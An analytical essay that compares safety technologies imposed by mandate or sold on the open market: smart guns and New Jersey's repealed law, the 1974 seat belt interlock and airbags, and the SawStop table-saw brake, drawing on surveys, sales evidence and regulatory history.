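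After the attorney general's finding in December 2014, any dealer could have pointed out that selling the iP1 would not trigger a ban. If fear of the countdown had been the main obstacle, some shop should then have been willing to stock the pistol. Yet Armatix never sold it in the United States, as far as Maryland's handgun regulators know. In 2016 the company announced a more powerful 9mm model for the following year, according to NRA-ILA's *Armatix Plans 9mm “Smart Gun” for U.S. Market* (2016), but the regulators have no record of American sales of that model either. This test is imperfect because the threats were recent and Armatix had by then lost millions of euros on the launch and parted with Ernst Mauch, the iP1's designer and the company's former chief executive.

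The iP1 would have struggled in any case. The pistol cost $1,399 and the watch another $399, while ordinary .22 pistols from Walther, Browning, Ruger and Smith & Wesson cost between $319 and $379. The NRA had a team trained by Armatix test the pistol at a shooting range in May 2014 and published the results in America's 1st Freedom as *We Test The Armatix iP1, The Not-So-Smart Gun* (2015). Pairing the pistol with the watch took 20 minutes at first, and anyone could fire the pistol until it was paired. After that, starting it up took at least seven button presses and 12 seconds. Three or four misfires per magazine were common, which is about a third of the shots in a ten-round magazine. In the first section's example, a buyer who relied on the gun for self-defense would abandon the gun at a failure rate of 0.7 percent.

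The NRA was not a neutral tester, and Mauch maintained that the pistol worked perfectly. But no one disputes its price or small caliber. The Trace later reported that people without the watch could also defeat the lock. A mother who wanted to keep a gun from her son could have bought an ordinary pistol and a good safe for much less than $1,798.

It is harder to say whether a better smart gun would have found many buyers in those years. Welty cited surveys in which 14 to 59 percent of gun owners expressed interest, a range too wide to settle the question, and no police force had agreed to use a smart gun by mid-2014. There is a hint in the history of an older product, a shotgun developed in the late 1990s by a Florida company, iGun Technology. It unlocked when it detected a ring on the user's finger. New Jersey's law covered only handguns, so selling the shotgun could not have started the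 countdown, yet as far as the Maryland regulators know, it never went on sale. The law cannot explain that failure, except perhaps by turning gun owners against smart guns in general.

Opposition to smart guns also predated the law, as Colt and Smith & Wesson had both discovered. But their cases are weaker evidence that the law was not to blame than they seem, because gun owners were reacting largely to regulation that came with the technology. New Jersey's law attached regulation to every smart gun that met its definition, including those from companies that wanted no part in the regulation. The law probably made the existing hostility worse and gave opponents an obvious target.

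The timing of later launches is weak evidence that New Jersey's mandate backfired. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) counts three smart guns on sale by June 2026, after many years with none. The board notes that this progress roughly coincided with the repeal of New Jersey's mandate and takes this as evidence that such mandates backfire. But in June 2024, five years after the repeal, the board had found no smart gun reliably available (Maryland Handgun Roster Board 2024). A new pistol takes years to develop, so the repeal could still have helped, but fingerprint and face sensors also improved greatly over the same period.

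The law may also have had little to suppress in its first decade. A federal review found no smart gun commercially available in 2013, and researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology said in 2014 that they needed about two more years to solve the engineering problems of their own design. The law could still have done harm by discouraging investment before any product was ready. Colt, Remington and the Belgian maker FN worked on smart guns and appear to have stopped, though the Maryland board says the reasons are not objectively known.

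The law probably helped to end the iP1's American launch in 2014, but the pistol was too expensive and too weak to have sold widely anyway. The law probably also delayed other companies' smart guns by some years, since it gave large makers and dealers a good reason to stay away. But it was probably not the main barrier, because its repeal does not seem to have drawn many new companies into the market. The Maryland board found in 2026 that the recent launches came from a few small firms that had worked on the technology for years, and that the number of developers had not changed much.

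## Smart guns sold without a mandate since 2019

By mid-2026, seven years after New Jersey repealed its mandate, three small companies (Biofire, Lodestar and Free State Firearms) were selling 9mm smart guns in the United States. None has disclosed how many it has sold. Most of the evidence about demand comes from surveys, whose results differ widely.

### The three pistols

Biofire's pistol, which starts at $1,499, unlocks when it recognizes its owner's fingerprint or face. The company says this works without delay in the dark and when the owner is wearing gloves or a face covering, though Cohen notes that a lack of independent reviews makes such claims hard to check. The pistol weighs 2.6 pounds unloaded, while a Glock 19, an ordinary pistol, weighs 1.9 pounds with a loaded magazine and is more than an inch shorter. The Biofire's bulk makes it better suited to keeping by the bed than to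 carrying in a holster.

Lodestar's LNK9 has fingerprint sensors in the grip and a PIN pad as a second way to unlock it. The company lists it at $994.99. According to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*, the gun stores up to 50 fingerprints, and Lodestar stresses that nobody can disable it remotely. The company recommends charging it every day, although a "deep sleep" mode extends battery life to five days.

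Free State Firearms makes the Sentry by adding a radio lock and a battery to a Colt 1911 pistol. The gun fires only when it is very close to a ring on the user's hand, and the company says it unlocks in about a fifth of a second. It costs between $1,895 and $3,495. In 2026, the sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, which has about 2,700 residents, issued it to deputies who transport prisoners. The appeal, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Baldwin's Free State Firearms makes 'landmark' law enforcement sale*, is that a prisoner who grabs a deputy's Sentry can't shoot him with it. For these deputies, most of the safety benefit is private because the lock protects the person carrying the gun.

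Few home buyers face that risk, and they have a cheaper way to keep a gun from a child. Cohen puts a typical handgun at $400 to $800 and a basic safe at $150 to $500, so the mother in the first section could buy both for $550 to $1,300. Biofire's pistol costs more than that. Lodestar's falls in the middle of the range, so price alone need not stop her from buying it, but she would still have to trust its electronics more than her own ability to open a safe quickly.

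### Maryland's assessment

Maryland requires its Handgun Roster Board, which decides which handguns dealers in the state may sell, to review smart guns every year. Of the three pistols in the board's July 2026 report, only Lodestar's was new that year, and the board had not yet voted on it. The report treated all three as arrivals of the past year, but Maryland Handgun Roster Board (2025) had already counted Biofire's pistol as on sale in the state and noted reports that the Sentry was on sale elsewhere.

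The board found that distribution remained limited and that no major manufacturer had announced plans for a smart gun. Ruger told its shareholders that a gun that sells well at one price may not sell at all for $100 more, and that its customers had very little interest in smart guns. American Outdoor Brands, which then owned Smith & Wesson, said in February 2019 that the technology was neither reliable nor commercially viable. The NSSF, the industry's trade association, quotes both companies approvingly (NSSF 2019). The companies had reason to defend their inaction, but they would also have had reason to enter the market if they had thought it was large.

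When the board approved Biofire's pistol in December 2024, some members objected, and the board has since stressed that approval is not an endorsement. The objecting members worried that the electronics and batteries could fail when the owner needed the gun, and that someone could hack the pistol to bypass the lock or even make it fire automatically. According to The Trace, $15 worth of magnets beat the lock on the Armatix pistol. A thief could learn to use them but a four-year-old could not, so how much a bypass matters depends on who is holding the gun.

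The board also objected to Biofire marketing its pistol as one that an owner can leave out in the living room. Members could not see how this would comply with Maryland's safe-storage rules, and thought it might make owners careless with their guns. They also thought people might buy several guns, since each model suits only a narrow use. An owner might, for example, keep a Biofire by the bed and carry an ordinary Glock.

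### Why the surveys disagree

In an October 2013 telephone poll of 1,200 adults commissioned by the gun industry's trade association, 14 percent said they were likely to buy a smart gun and 74 percent said they were not (NSSF, 2013). Two years later, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Northeastern universities surveyed 3,949 adults online. They asked how willing people would be, if they were buying a new handgun, to choose "a childproof gun that fires only for authorized users" (The Trace, 2016). *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reported that 58.8 percent were willing, 18.2 percent were unwilling and the rest were undecided.

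*Do Americans want to buy 'smart' guns?* (Wallace, 2017) reported a smaller online survey that asked people to choose between a smart gun and a traditional one and left out the word "childproof". In 2016, a second Johns Hopkins team asked 1,444 gun owners about a smart gun that cost $300 more than an ordinary one. The team included Cassandra Crifasi, a public health professor who is now a member of Maryland's board. In 2023, the polling company Premise surveyed 2,000 people.

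| Survey | Respondents | Price in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun industry, 2013 | 1,200 adults, by phone | Asked separately | 14% likely to buy |
| Three universities, 2015 | 3,949 adults, online | None | 59% willing, including about 40% of gun owners |
| Wallace, 2016 | 261 gun owners and 263 non-owners, online | None | 46% of owners and 62% of non-owners prefer a smart gun |
| Johns Hopkins, 2016 | 1,444 gun owners, online | $300 extra | 18 or 19% of owners likely to buy |
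| Premise, 2023 | 2,000 people | None | 60% of gun owners interested |

In the Johns Hopkins survey, 18 or 19 percent said they were likely to buy at the higher price (accounts differ on the figure), and only 5 percent said they were very likely to.

The surveys disagree partly because they polled different groups. Gun owners were less interested than other people in both surveys that compared them, and owners buy most of the guns. Among owners alone, the results were similar, at a little over 40 percent in the 2015 survey and 46 percent in Wallace's, even though Wallace asked a harder question and used a sample that was not nationally representative.

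NSSF's *Smart Guns, Dumb Survey* (2016) blamed the word "childproof" for the interest found in the 2015 survey, arguing that almost anyone would approve of a childproof gun and that no gun is childproof. The complaint has some force. People with children at home showed high interest in that survey, while Wallace, who didn't use the word, found no significant link between having children and interest. But gun owners were not much less interested in Wallace's survey, which suggests that the word did not produce most of the enthusiasm. The association also argued that people who answer online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology. That cannot explain much either, since the Johns Hopkins team surveyed owners online and still found low demand.

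Price probably explains more. Between 40 and 60 percent of gun owners were interested when asked without mention of price, but fewer than 20 percent were when asked about a $300 premium. The industry's earlier poll found that a majority would pay nothing extra. The Johns Hopkins researchers conceded that $300 was too low. Biofire's pistol costs roughly $700 to $1,100 more than a typical handgun. Lodestar's costs about $200 to $600 more, so the survey is a better guide to its prospects.

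Survey answers also depend on the type of question. The 2015 survey and Wallace's asked people to imagine that they were already buying a gun, so someone with no plans to buy one could choose the smart gun and still be an unlikely customer. The industry's poll also described the technology, including its reliance on a battery, and 74 percent of respondents then doubted that such a gun would be reliable. In the Johns Hopkins survey, 70 percent of owners worried about reliability. In Marketplace's *Gun owners want smart guns on the market but don't want to* (2019), Crifasi said that most people bought guns for hunting forty years earlier and now buy them mainly for self-defense, which makes a misfire far more serious.

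In the same survey, 79 percent of owners supported letting dealers sell smart guns alongside ordinary ones. The survey took place only two years after threats had forced a Maryland shop to drop the Armatix pistol. Most gun owners evidently disagreed with the people who made those threats and were content for others to buy a product they did not want themselves.

### Buyers who are already careful

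The Trace reported that owners who already stored their guns safely were 50 percent more likely than others to be interested in buying a smart gun. This makes sense because people who worry about a child finding a pistol tend to like both safes and smart guns, and people who think a safe would slow them down will probably object to a fingerprint reader for the same reason. But a smart gun prevents few accidents in a home where the old gun was already in a safe. Crifasi concluded that advocates should concentrate on safe storage instead.

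This selection probably removes only part of the benefit. *Storage Practices of US Gun Owners in 2016* (2018), which draws on the same 1,444 owners, found that 46 percent stored all their guns safely. If these owners are 1.5 times as likely as the others to buy a smart gun, they will make up about 56 percent of buyers. Of every 100 smart guns, 44 would then go to the less careful owners, who need them most. That is about a fifth fewer than the 54 they would get if storage habits made no difference. This assumes that people buy in line with their answers, and those who pay $1,499 may be a more cautious group.

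What buyers do with their other guns could matter more. Splitting should be rare among people who would have to buy a second pistol, but many smart gun buyers will already own another pistol. If that pistol stays unlocked in a drawer, their children are almost as exposed as before. Careful owners could even become less safe if they trust Biofire's marketing and move a gun from the safe to the living room.

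Some people who buy smart guns will be first-time gun owners. In Wallace's survey, non-owners preferred smart guns more often than owners did, though they were also more likely to say they would never buy any gun. The Johns Hopkins researchers worried that smart guns might lead non-owners to buy one, and the Violence Policy Center has made the same argument. A household that had no gun before takes on a new risk, because a smart gun will still fire for an owner who is suicidal or violent.

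### Why Biofire opposes mandates

Biofire sells smart guns but campaigns against laws that make shops stock them. It raised the subject with Maryland's board without being asked and has testified in several states, often citing New Jersey's experience.

Biofire has sound commercial reasons not to campaign for mandates. If each of New Jersey's 300 or so gun shops had to stock one smart gun and chose Biofire's cheapest package at full price, the company would take in about $450,000, a small sum compared with the more than $38 million it had raised from investors by late 2024. A campaign would risk the goodwill of gun owners across the country and the acceptance of the trade association, which says it has no quarrel with smart guns as long as buyers are free to choose. Cohen points out that the association's logo appears on Biofire's website. A ban on ordinary handguns would be worth much more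 to Biofire, but Cohen regards one as a political non-starter.

Biofire also sells only through its own website, so it doesn't need shop owners willing to display the gun and face a boycott. The company benefits from opposing mandates whether or not mandates hold back the technology, so its testimony that they do is weak evidence.

### What the missing sales figures hide

Without sales figures, we can't tell whether the 19 percent of gun owners who called themselves likely buyers meant it. Cohen applies that share to the roughly 85 million American adults who own guns and gets about 16 million interested people. That is about twice the 8.1 million handguns that reached the US market in 2023, so sales to even a small fraction of them would make a healthy business. The big gunmakers have stayed out of the market, which suggests they don't expect that many sales.

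Biometric Update cites a market research estimate of $87.8 million for US smart gun sales in 2024, but warns readers to treat it cautiously. At Biofire's starting price, that would be more than 58,000 pistols, in a year when Biofire had only just begun shipping and the Sentry did not reach the public until November. The estimate is very hard to believe unless it counts other products.

A sales total for the three companies would be hard to interpret. Low sales could be due to price, distrust of electronics, or hardly any shops carrying the guns. Even if sales were high, the safety gain would depend on whether the buyers had children at home, gave up their old guns, or had never owned a gun. Reliability is also uncertain, since Maryland's board knows of no public evaluation of smart guns since 2013.

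### Guns that would refuse certain targets

In Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), Zaid Al-Ali proposes a gun that owners would find harder to accept than a smart gun. It would use AI to recognize its target and would not fire at plainly unlawful ones, such as children in a school or civilians in a war. Al-Ali would start with public funding and government purchasing and, if the guns proved reliable, eventually require the feature in all new civilian and military firearms. He accepts that the system would sometimes misjudge a target because of poor light or a person's height or posture, but compares this with the errors people tolerate in self-driving cars. He also expects some attackers to switch weapons, and argues that a law should be judged by how much total harm it prevents. That argument is strongest for soldiers, because an army chooses their rifles, and a panicking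 soldier whose rifle will not fire at a child is unlikely to draw a pistol and try again. A civilian planning a school shooting could choose one of the millions of ordinary guns already in circulation. Law-abiding buyers would also have little reason to choose the new gun. A smart gun protects its owner's family by stopping other people from firing it, whereas this one restricts the owner, almost exclusively benefits strangers, and could mistake a crouching burglar for a child.

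## Cars: the 1974 seat belt interlock and the slow success of the airbag

Smart guns have always had to compete with ordinary pistols. In late 1973 a federal rule spared car makers that problem by leading nearly all of them to install seat belt interlocks at once. A new car would not start until the people in its front seats had fastened their belts. Belt use rose sharply, but drivers found they could disable the interlock by pulling out a plug, and Congress banned the rule fourteen months after it took effect. The airbag, which regulators had wanted all along, did not become common until the 1990s, by which time it helped sell cars.

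### Why regulators accepted the interlock

New cars already had seat belts, but few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore originally wanted passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, rather than an interlock. The leading candidate was the airbag. Car makers objected to the cost and the deadline.

*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history by a former insurance executive who favored airbags, uses White House tapes and memos to trace what happened next. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon, who told his aide John Ehrlichman to stop the airbag rule. The transportation secretary, John Volpe, protested and then negotiated a compromise with the car makers. It delayed the requirement for passive restraints until August 1975 and let car makers install belts with an interlock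 instead during the two years before that.

NHTSA cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because none existed. Its administrator later said the interlock let the agency grant the delay while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use. Ford had promoted the idea, but General Motors (GM) and Chrysler warned that the device would be unreliable. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) does, however, describe one trial that the agency funded before the cars went on sale. Rental-car drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with an interlock, on about 50 percent with only a buzzer and warning light, and on 23 percent with neither. The difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

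Cars from 1972 and 1973 already had a buzzer, which drivers silenced by leaving the belt buckled behind them. The interlock closed that loophole by checking the order of events. The starter motor would not turn unless the driver sat down first and then buckled the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. He had to do this every time he started the car, even just to let the engine idle. The 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt that joined the lap and shoulder straps.

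### What drivers did

NHTSA paid for a study in which observers stood at intersections in 19 cities and recorded who was wearing a belt. Interviewers then telephoned some of the owners. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reported the first results, and *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) followed the same models into the next year.

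| Front-seat occupants wearing belts | February 1974 | October 1974 | June 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 cars, lap and shoulder | 64% | 41% | 35% |
| 1974 cars, any belt | 76% | 51% | 43% |
| 1973 cars, lap and shoulder | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| 1973 cars, any belt | 27% | 28% | 20% |

Counting everyone who wore any belt gives the fairer comparison, because the one-piece design encouraged people to wear both straps with or without an interlock. On that measure, belt use in February 1974 was 49 percentage points higher in the 1974 cars than in older cars. By June 1975 the gap had shrunk by more than half, to 23 points, though belt use was still about twice as high in the 1974 cars.

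In the first telephone survey, 33 percent of owners said someone had disabled the interlock, and another 13 percent said they got around it in other ways. Most of those with a disabled interlock said someone had unplugged the seat sensor. Others buckled the belt behind their backs, hooked it to the door handle, or started the engine without sitting down. Their main complaints were that the belt was uncomfortable, inconvenient or unnecessary on short trips. Nineteen percent reported a malfunction, most often a car that would not start even with the belt fastened, and about half of those were still driving with the fault. Even among drivers who usually wore both straps, 41 percent viewed the interlock unfavorably.

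The unconstrained rival was the same car with the interlock unplugged. The rule kept that version out of showrooms, but any owner could easily make it. It drove just as well and cost nothing extra, so the quality and price terms drop out of the first section's inequality. A driver would disable the interlock when f·d > s + k, meaning when the nuisance outweighed the safety he thought he was giving up plus the few minutes' work of unplugging it.

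Belt use was higher in cars with a less forceful device. For a short period, makers sold 1975 cars with the starter lock disconnected but with a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver buckled up. When interviewers called in December 1975, 70 percent of these owners said they wore a belt, compared with 50 percent of owners whose cars had come with an interlock. Observers who watched a smaller group on the road found 65 percent and 50 percent wearing belts. Owners had disabled 36 percent of the interlocks and 20 percent of the persistent reminders. The cars were not assigned at random, and owners had kept the interlock cars a month longer on average. Still, a constraint that most owners keep can protect more people than a stricter one that many remove.

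### How Congress ended it

By mid-October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that over 98 percent were hostile. Dealers said the device was costing them sales. In August 1974, after a debate full of stories about stranded motorists and appeals to individual liberty, the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the number and intensity of voters' letters had impressed members. In September the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar ban. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, President Ford (1974) still urged Americans to buckle up.

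The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) explains that the new law went further than repeal. It barred the department from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way of meeting its safety standard. It also barred the department from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, which ruled out a persistent reminder. The light and buzzer that replaced the interlock lasted four to eight seconds and had little effect. In the December 1975 survey, 33 percent of owners with the short reminder said they wore a belt, compared with 24 percent of those whose cars had come with no warning.

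Congress also gave itself 60 days to veto any future airbag rule. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected public resistance. Anger at the interlock, which interfered with every trip, had helped to delay airbags, even though drivers would hardly ever notice them.

### A device that asked nothing of the driver

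An airbag inflates when a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash, then deflates at once. By May 1975 GM's airbag cars had been on the road for a total of 11,000 car-years, and their airbags had inflated 44 times, or once every 250 car-years. A person who starts a car four times a day would face an interlock about 365,000 times in 250 years. The airbag reduces f, the share of uses that are blocked, to almost zero, and the burden on the buyer is almost entirely the added price.

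The main technical dispute was whether airbags protected people as well as belts. Four GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent of the victims, while lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent if everyone had worn them. By those figures, airbags save more lives when fewer than about 58 percent of people wear both straps. GM's estimate for lap belts alone was 17 percent. If GM's estimates are applied to the belt use observed in 1974 cars, the interlock would have saved about 22 percent of victims in February 1974 but only 12 percent by June 1975, falling behind the airbag in about August 1974. Even this comparison probably overstates the benefit of belts, because people who don't wear them tend to have more crashes, according to the National Academies. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that campaigned for airbags, also argued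 that GM's sample contained too many severe single-car crashes.

GM had planned to build 100,000 airbag cars in the 1974 model year and a million in the next. It cut those plans to 50,000 and 100,000, and sold about 10,000 in all. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) put the total on the road at about 11,000, including fleet cars. In a GM telephone survey of 475 buyers of large Oldsmobiles, 11 percent had considered the airbag and 3 percent had bought it. Yet 57 percent thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial if installed in all cars. About a third expressed a great deal of interest at $100, but only 1 percent did at $300.

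Buyers may have valued their own safety despite the low sales. GM offered airbags only on Cadillacs and some large Buicks and Oldsmobiles, at a time when the energy crisis was sharply reducing demand for big cars. GM also said it was losing $250 on each system, so it had little reason to promote them. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983), a study for NHTSA, concluded that a seller would first have to ease consumers' fears and doubts about airbags.

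Airbags were expensive partly because few were sold. Time estimated that they would cost perhaps $200 a car if every car had them, while Iacocca expected an optional one to sell for $335. Suppliers had stopped production work because they couldn't count on orders. A mandate would therefore have made airbags cheaper for people who already wanted them, as well as forcing other buyers to take them.

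### Ford's 1956 safety package

Car makers had believed since the 1950s that safety does not sell. Ford built its marketing for the 1956 model year around safety. Safety door latches and a deep-dish steering wheel were standard, and buyers could add seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors. Ford's own survey found that 60 percent of the public had heard and understood the message, and orders for seat belts far exceeded its plans.

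But Chevrolet outsold Ford by a wide margin early in the model year, and Ford quietly switched to other themes. Many in the industry concluded that safety had driven customers away, while some Ford executives thought sales would have been even lower without the campaign. Either could be right, because nobody knows what Ford would have sold with a different campaign, and Chevrolet had outsold it in 1955 too. The demand for belts is better evidence than total sales. It shows that Ford buyers were willing to pay extra for safety, even if safety did not persuade many Chevrolet buyers to switch. But none of the features stopped a driver from doing anything, so the episode is weak evidence about whether customers will tolerate a constraint.

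### The 1984 rule

In 1977 a new transportation secretary, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in all cars by the 1984 model year. Carmakers could comply with either airbags or automatic belts, which close around the occupant when the door shuts, and they planned to use belts in about 99 percent of cars. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them that way, so NHTSA no longer expected much benefit from the rule, which would cost about $1 billion. The Reagan administration rescinded the order in 1981.

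Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that the agency had not adequately justified the reversal and must reconsider. The Court held that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. It did not order the government to require airbags, but the agency could not keep its reversal without a better explanation.

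The next secretary, Elizabeth Dole, responded with a conditional mandate (Dole 1984, *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*). It required automatic protection in 10 percent of new cars from September 1986, 25 percent a year later, 40 percent the year after that, and all of them from September 1989. The last step would lapse if states with two thirds of the US population passed seat belt laws by April 1989. To encourage airbags, the mandate counted a car as one and a half cars toward the quota if it protected its driver by some means other than an automatic belt.

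Car makers had favored belt laws for years. Such laws would cost them almost nothing, while airbags would cost a great deal. At least a dozen state legislatures had considered belt laws in 1972 without passing one. After 1984 the industry set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, and campaigned for them nationwide. When the group closed in 1992, state belt laws covered 93 percent of the population. The makers still did not escape the mandate, because the rule counted only laws that met certain conditions, including a fine of at least $25, and many state laws did not meet them.

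Dole's condition worked because the companies with money and political influence wanted it to be met. New Jersey's smart gun law, by contrast, would be triggered by a smart gun going on sale, which gave gun makers and dealers a strong reason to prevent that. The car rule also took effect in stages before the deadline, which made waiting costly, and no single company could veto it. The country would be safer whether or not the condition was met. On GM's figures, belt laws alone would have saved more lives than airbags alone if more than about 58 percent of people had complied.

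Belt laws also lasted, although they applied to every trip, as the interlock had. One likely reason is that a driver who moves his car across a parking lot without a belt rarely meets a police officer, whereas the interlock stopped him every time. The law therefore interferes less with harmless exceptions, but it depends on enforcement. In a 2002 survey, 80 percent of people wore belts in states where police could stop a driver solely for not wearing one, compared with 69 percent in the other states. National belt use reached 86 percent in 2012, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

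### How airbags came to sell

Many makers first complied with the 1984 rule by installing automatic belts, including motorized shoulder straps that slid along a rail above the door. Drivers found these belts cumbersome and often forgot to fasten the separate lap belt, so they could slide under the strap in a crash. Airbags won because customers thought they were safer. By the early 1990s airbags had strong sales appeal, and Albaum notes that demand then led to their spread through Canada, Australia and much of Europe.

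In 1991 Congress required airbags in both front seats of all cars from the 1998 model year, and of light trucks a year later. The U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use* describes airbags as a supplement to belts and endorses state belt laws. Much of the market had already switched to airbags by then, so the statute mostly secured a change that the earlier rule and buyers had brought about. But passenger airbags could injure or kill children and small adults. Car makers and insurers responded by urging parents to put children in the back seat and by developing gentler designs.

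Insurers pay for injuries to people in other cars as well as to their own customers, so they gain from safety that an individual buyer may ignore. In 1973 Allstate offered a 30 percent discount on injury coverage for cars with airbags, but GM's airbag cars still sold poorly. Insurers probably achieved more by suing the government and publishing information.

Crash tests let buyers compare the safety of cars, which they could not judge in a showroom. NHTSA began publishing results with 1979 models and converted them to star ratings in the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, added its own frontal tests in 1995. Makers redesigned cars that did badly and advertised good scores. They evidently believed that buyers cared about the results, although this doesn't show how much extra those buyers would pay. A good score was also much easier to advertise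 than an interlock because it required no action from the driver.

### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation. He used trends from before 1966 to predict the death rate without federal safety standards, and found that the actual rate was no lower. Fewer occupants died in each accident, but more accidents and more pedestrian deaths canceled the gain.

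Leon Robertson, a researcher at the insurers' institute, replied that Peltzman's totals included motorcycles and trucks, which the car standards did not cover. Belt laws provide a more direct test. Within nine months of the Australian state of Victoria making belts compulsory, deaths among car occupants fell by 24 percent in the Melbourne area and 13 percent in the countryside, which would be surprising if drivers had fully offset the benefit by driving less carefully. That comparison leaves out pedestrians, whom careless drivers would also endanger. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, used data from American states and found that higher belt use reduced deaths among occupants, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car. Some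 drivers may well take more risks when they feel safer, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit of a belt.

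## Table saws: a safety brake that sold at a premium

Airbags sold well once buyers trusted them, partly because drivers didn't have to do anything to use them. A table saw brake that stops the blade when it touches skin also works without any action by the user. SawStop, an Oregon company, has sold the brake since 2004 in open competition with cheaper saws that lack it. A table saw's motor-driven circular blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods in the United States. Its *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that blade contact sent 26,500 people to emergency departments in 2017, about 2,800 of them with amputations. No other consumer product causes as many amputations, according to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*.

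### How the brake works

The saw puts a small electrical signal on its blade. Skin absorbs part of the signal on contact, but dry wood does not. When the electronics detect the drop, a brake grips the blade and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. This takes less than five milliseconds, according to *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report* (Israel, Baumann and Baxter, 2016), a study for CPSC. When CPSC's engineers pushed an artificial finger into the blade at one meter per second, the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters deep. Cuts of up to about 4 millimeters usually heal without complications. A faster hand gets a deeper cut, but SawStop told CPSC that none of more than 7,000 activations had led to a severe injury.

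Each activation ruins the blade and uses up the brake cartridge. CPSC put the cost at $95 for a new cartridge and $30 to $90 for a blade. SawStop estimated from its cartridge sales that the brake on a typical saw fires about once every nine years, so activations cost the owner only about $20 a year. About 8.2 million table saws were in use in 2017 and caused some 49,000 injuries that needed medical treatment, or one per saw every 167 years. The brake therefore fires about 18 times for every injury that an average saw would cause. SawStop's customers may use their saws more than most people do, and some activations come from touches too light to need a doctor, but many are probably false positives.

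Some false positives are predictable. Aluminum and very wet wood conduct electricity, so the saw would react to them as it does to a finger. The owner can switch to a bypass mode for these materials, and the brake turns back on the next time the saw starts. A driver who unplugged his seat belt interlock in 1974 disabled it permanently, whereas a saw owner has to turn off the brake every time he wants to work without it. CPSC acknowledged that some owners might do so unnecessarily, but had too little information to estimate how many.

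### Why the inventor became a manufacturer

Stephen Gass invented the brake in 1999 and offered it to established makers. Some makers told Israel and colleagues that he had wanted 10 percent of the retail price, a fee the makers thought unreasonable. Grizzly, which sells larger saws, said its talks with SawStop failed because SawStop insisted on a brake in every Grizzly model.

Besides paying the fee, a maker would have to redesign each saw to fit the brake and withstand the jolt when it fired. The makers' trade group estimated that this would cost each company $2 million to $10 million, while Gass said his own tooling had cost about $200,000 for his first large saw and $700,000 for his first small one. The biggest makers probably earned less than 1 percent of their revenue from table saws, so they had little to gain from the redesign. Putting the brake on one model would also have made it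 easier for someone injured on another model to argue that a safer design was feasible.

Gass and three friends founded SawStop in 2000, according to a company history reproduced by the retailer Wiseline Tools. In April 2003 they petitioned CPSC to require such technology on all table saws, and they shipped their first saw in August 2004. SawStop had a strong commercial reason to want a mandate because it held the patents, whereas Biofire, the smart gun maker, campaigns against mandates. Gass told Israel and colleagues that he would license the brake for 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price, but only if the government required it. He feared that without a mandate, licensees would undercut his saws and drive him out of business.

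### A high price and a small share

SawStop's saws are among the most expensive of each type. The table uses CPSC's 2023 figures, and its last column shows the regulator's estimate of the injury costs a brake would prevent over a saw's life.

| Type of saw | Usual price range | SawStop's prices | Injury costs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (small, portable) | $139–$1,399 | $900–$1,799 | $3,153 |
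| Contractor (larger, for workshops) | $599–$1,999 | $1,999–$2,398 | $5,175 |
| Cabinet (largest) | $1,399–$4,999 | $2,899–$5,949 | $11,579 |

The extra parts account for little of the price difference. In 2012 SawStop put their cost at $58 per saw, and Black & Decker estimated $74. SawStop also makes relatively few saws, has to recover its development costs, and advertises the saws' general quality as well as the brake. Some customers may be paying for a well-built saw, so the premium does not measure what they would pay for safety alone.

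In May 2014 SawStop (2014) announced that it had shipped its 50,000th saw, which put its share under 1 percent of the almost 5.8 million table saws that the whole industry shipped to the US market from 2006 to 2014. It also called its cabinet saw the best-selling one in North America, which is plausible because cabinet saws make up only 6 to 9 percent of the market and dozens of models compete for those sales. Bench saws account for nearly four fifths of the market, but SawStop did not sell one until 2015. It then charged at least $1,299, when most bench saws cost $199 to $799. According to the company's later history, there are "hundreds of thousands" of its saws worldwide, still a small fraction of the roughly 10 million table saws that CPSC estimated were in use in the United States in 2021.

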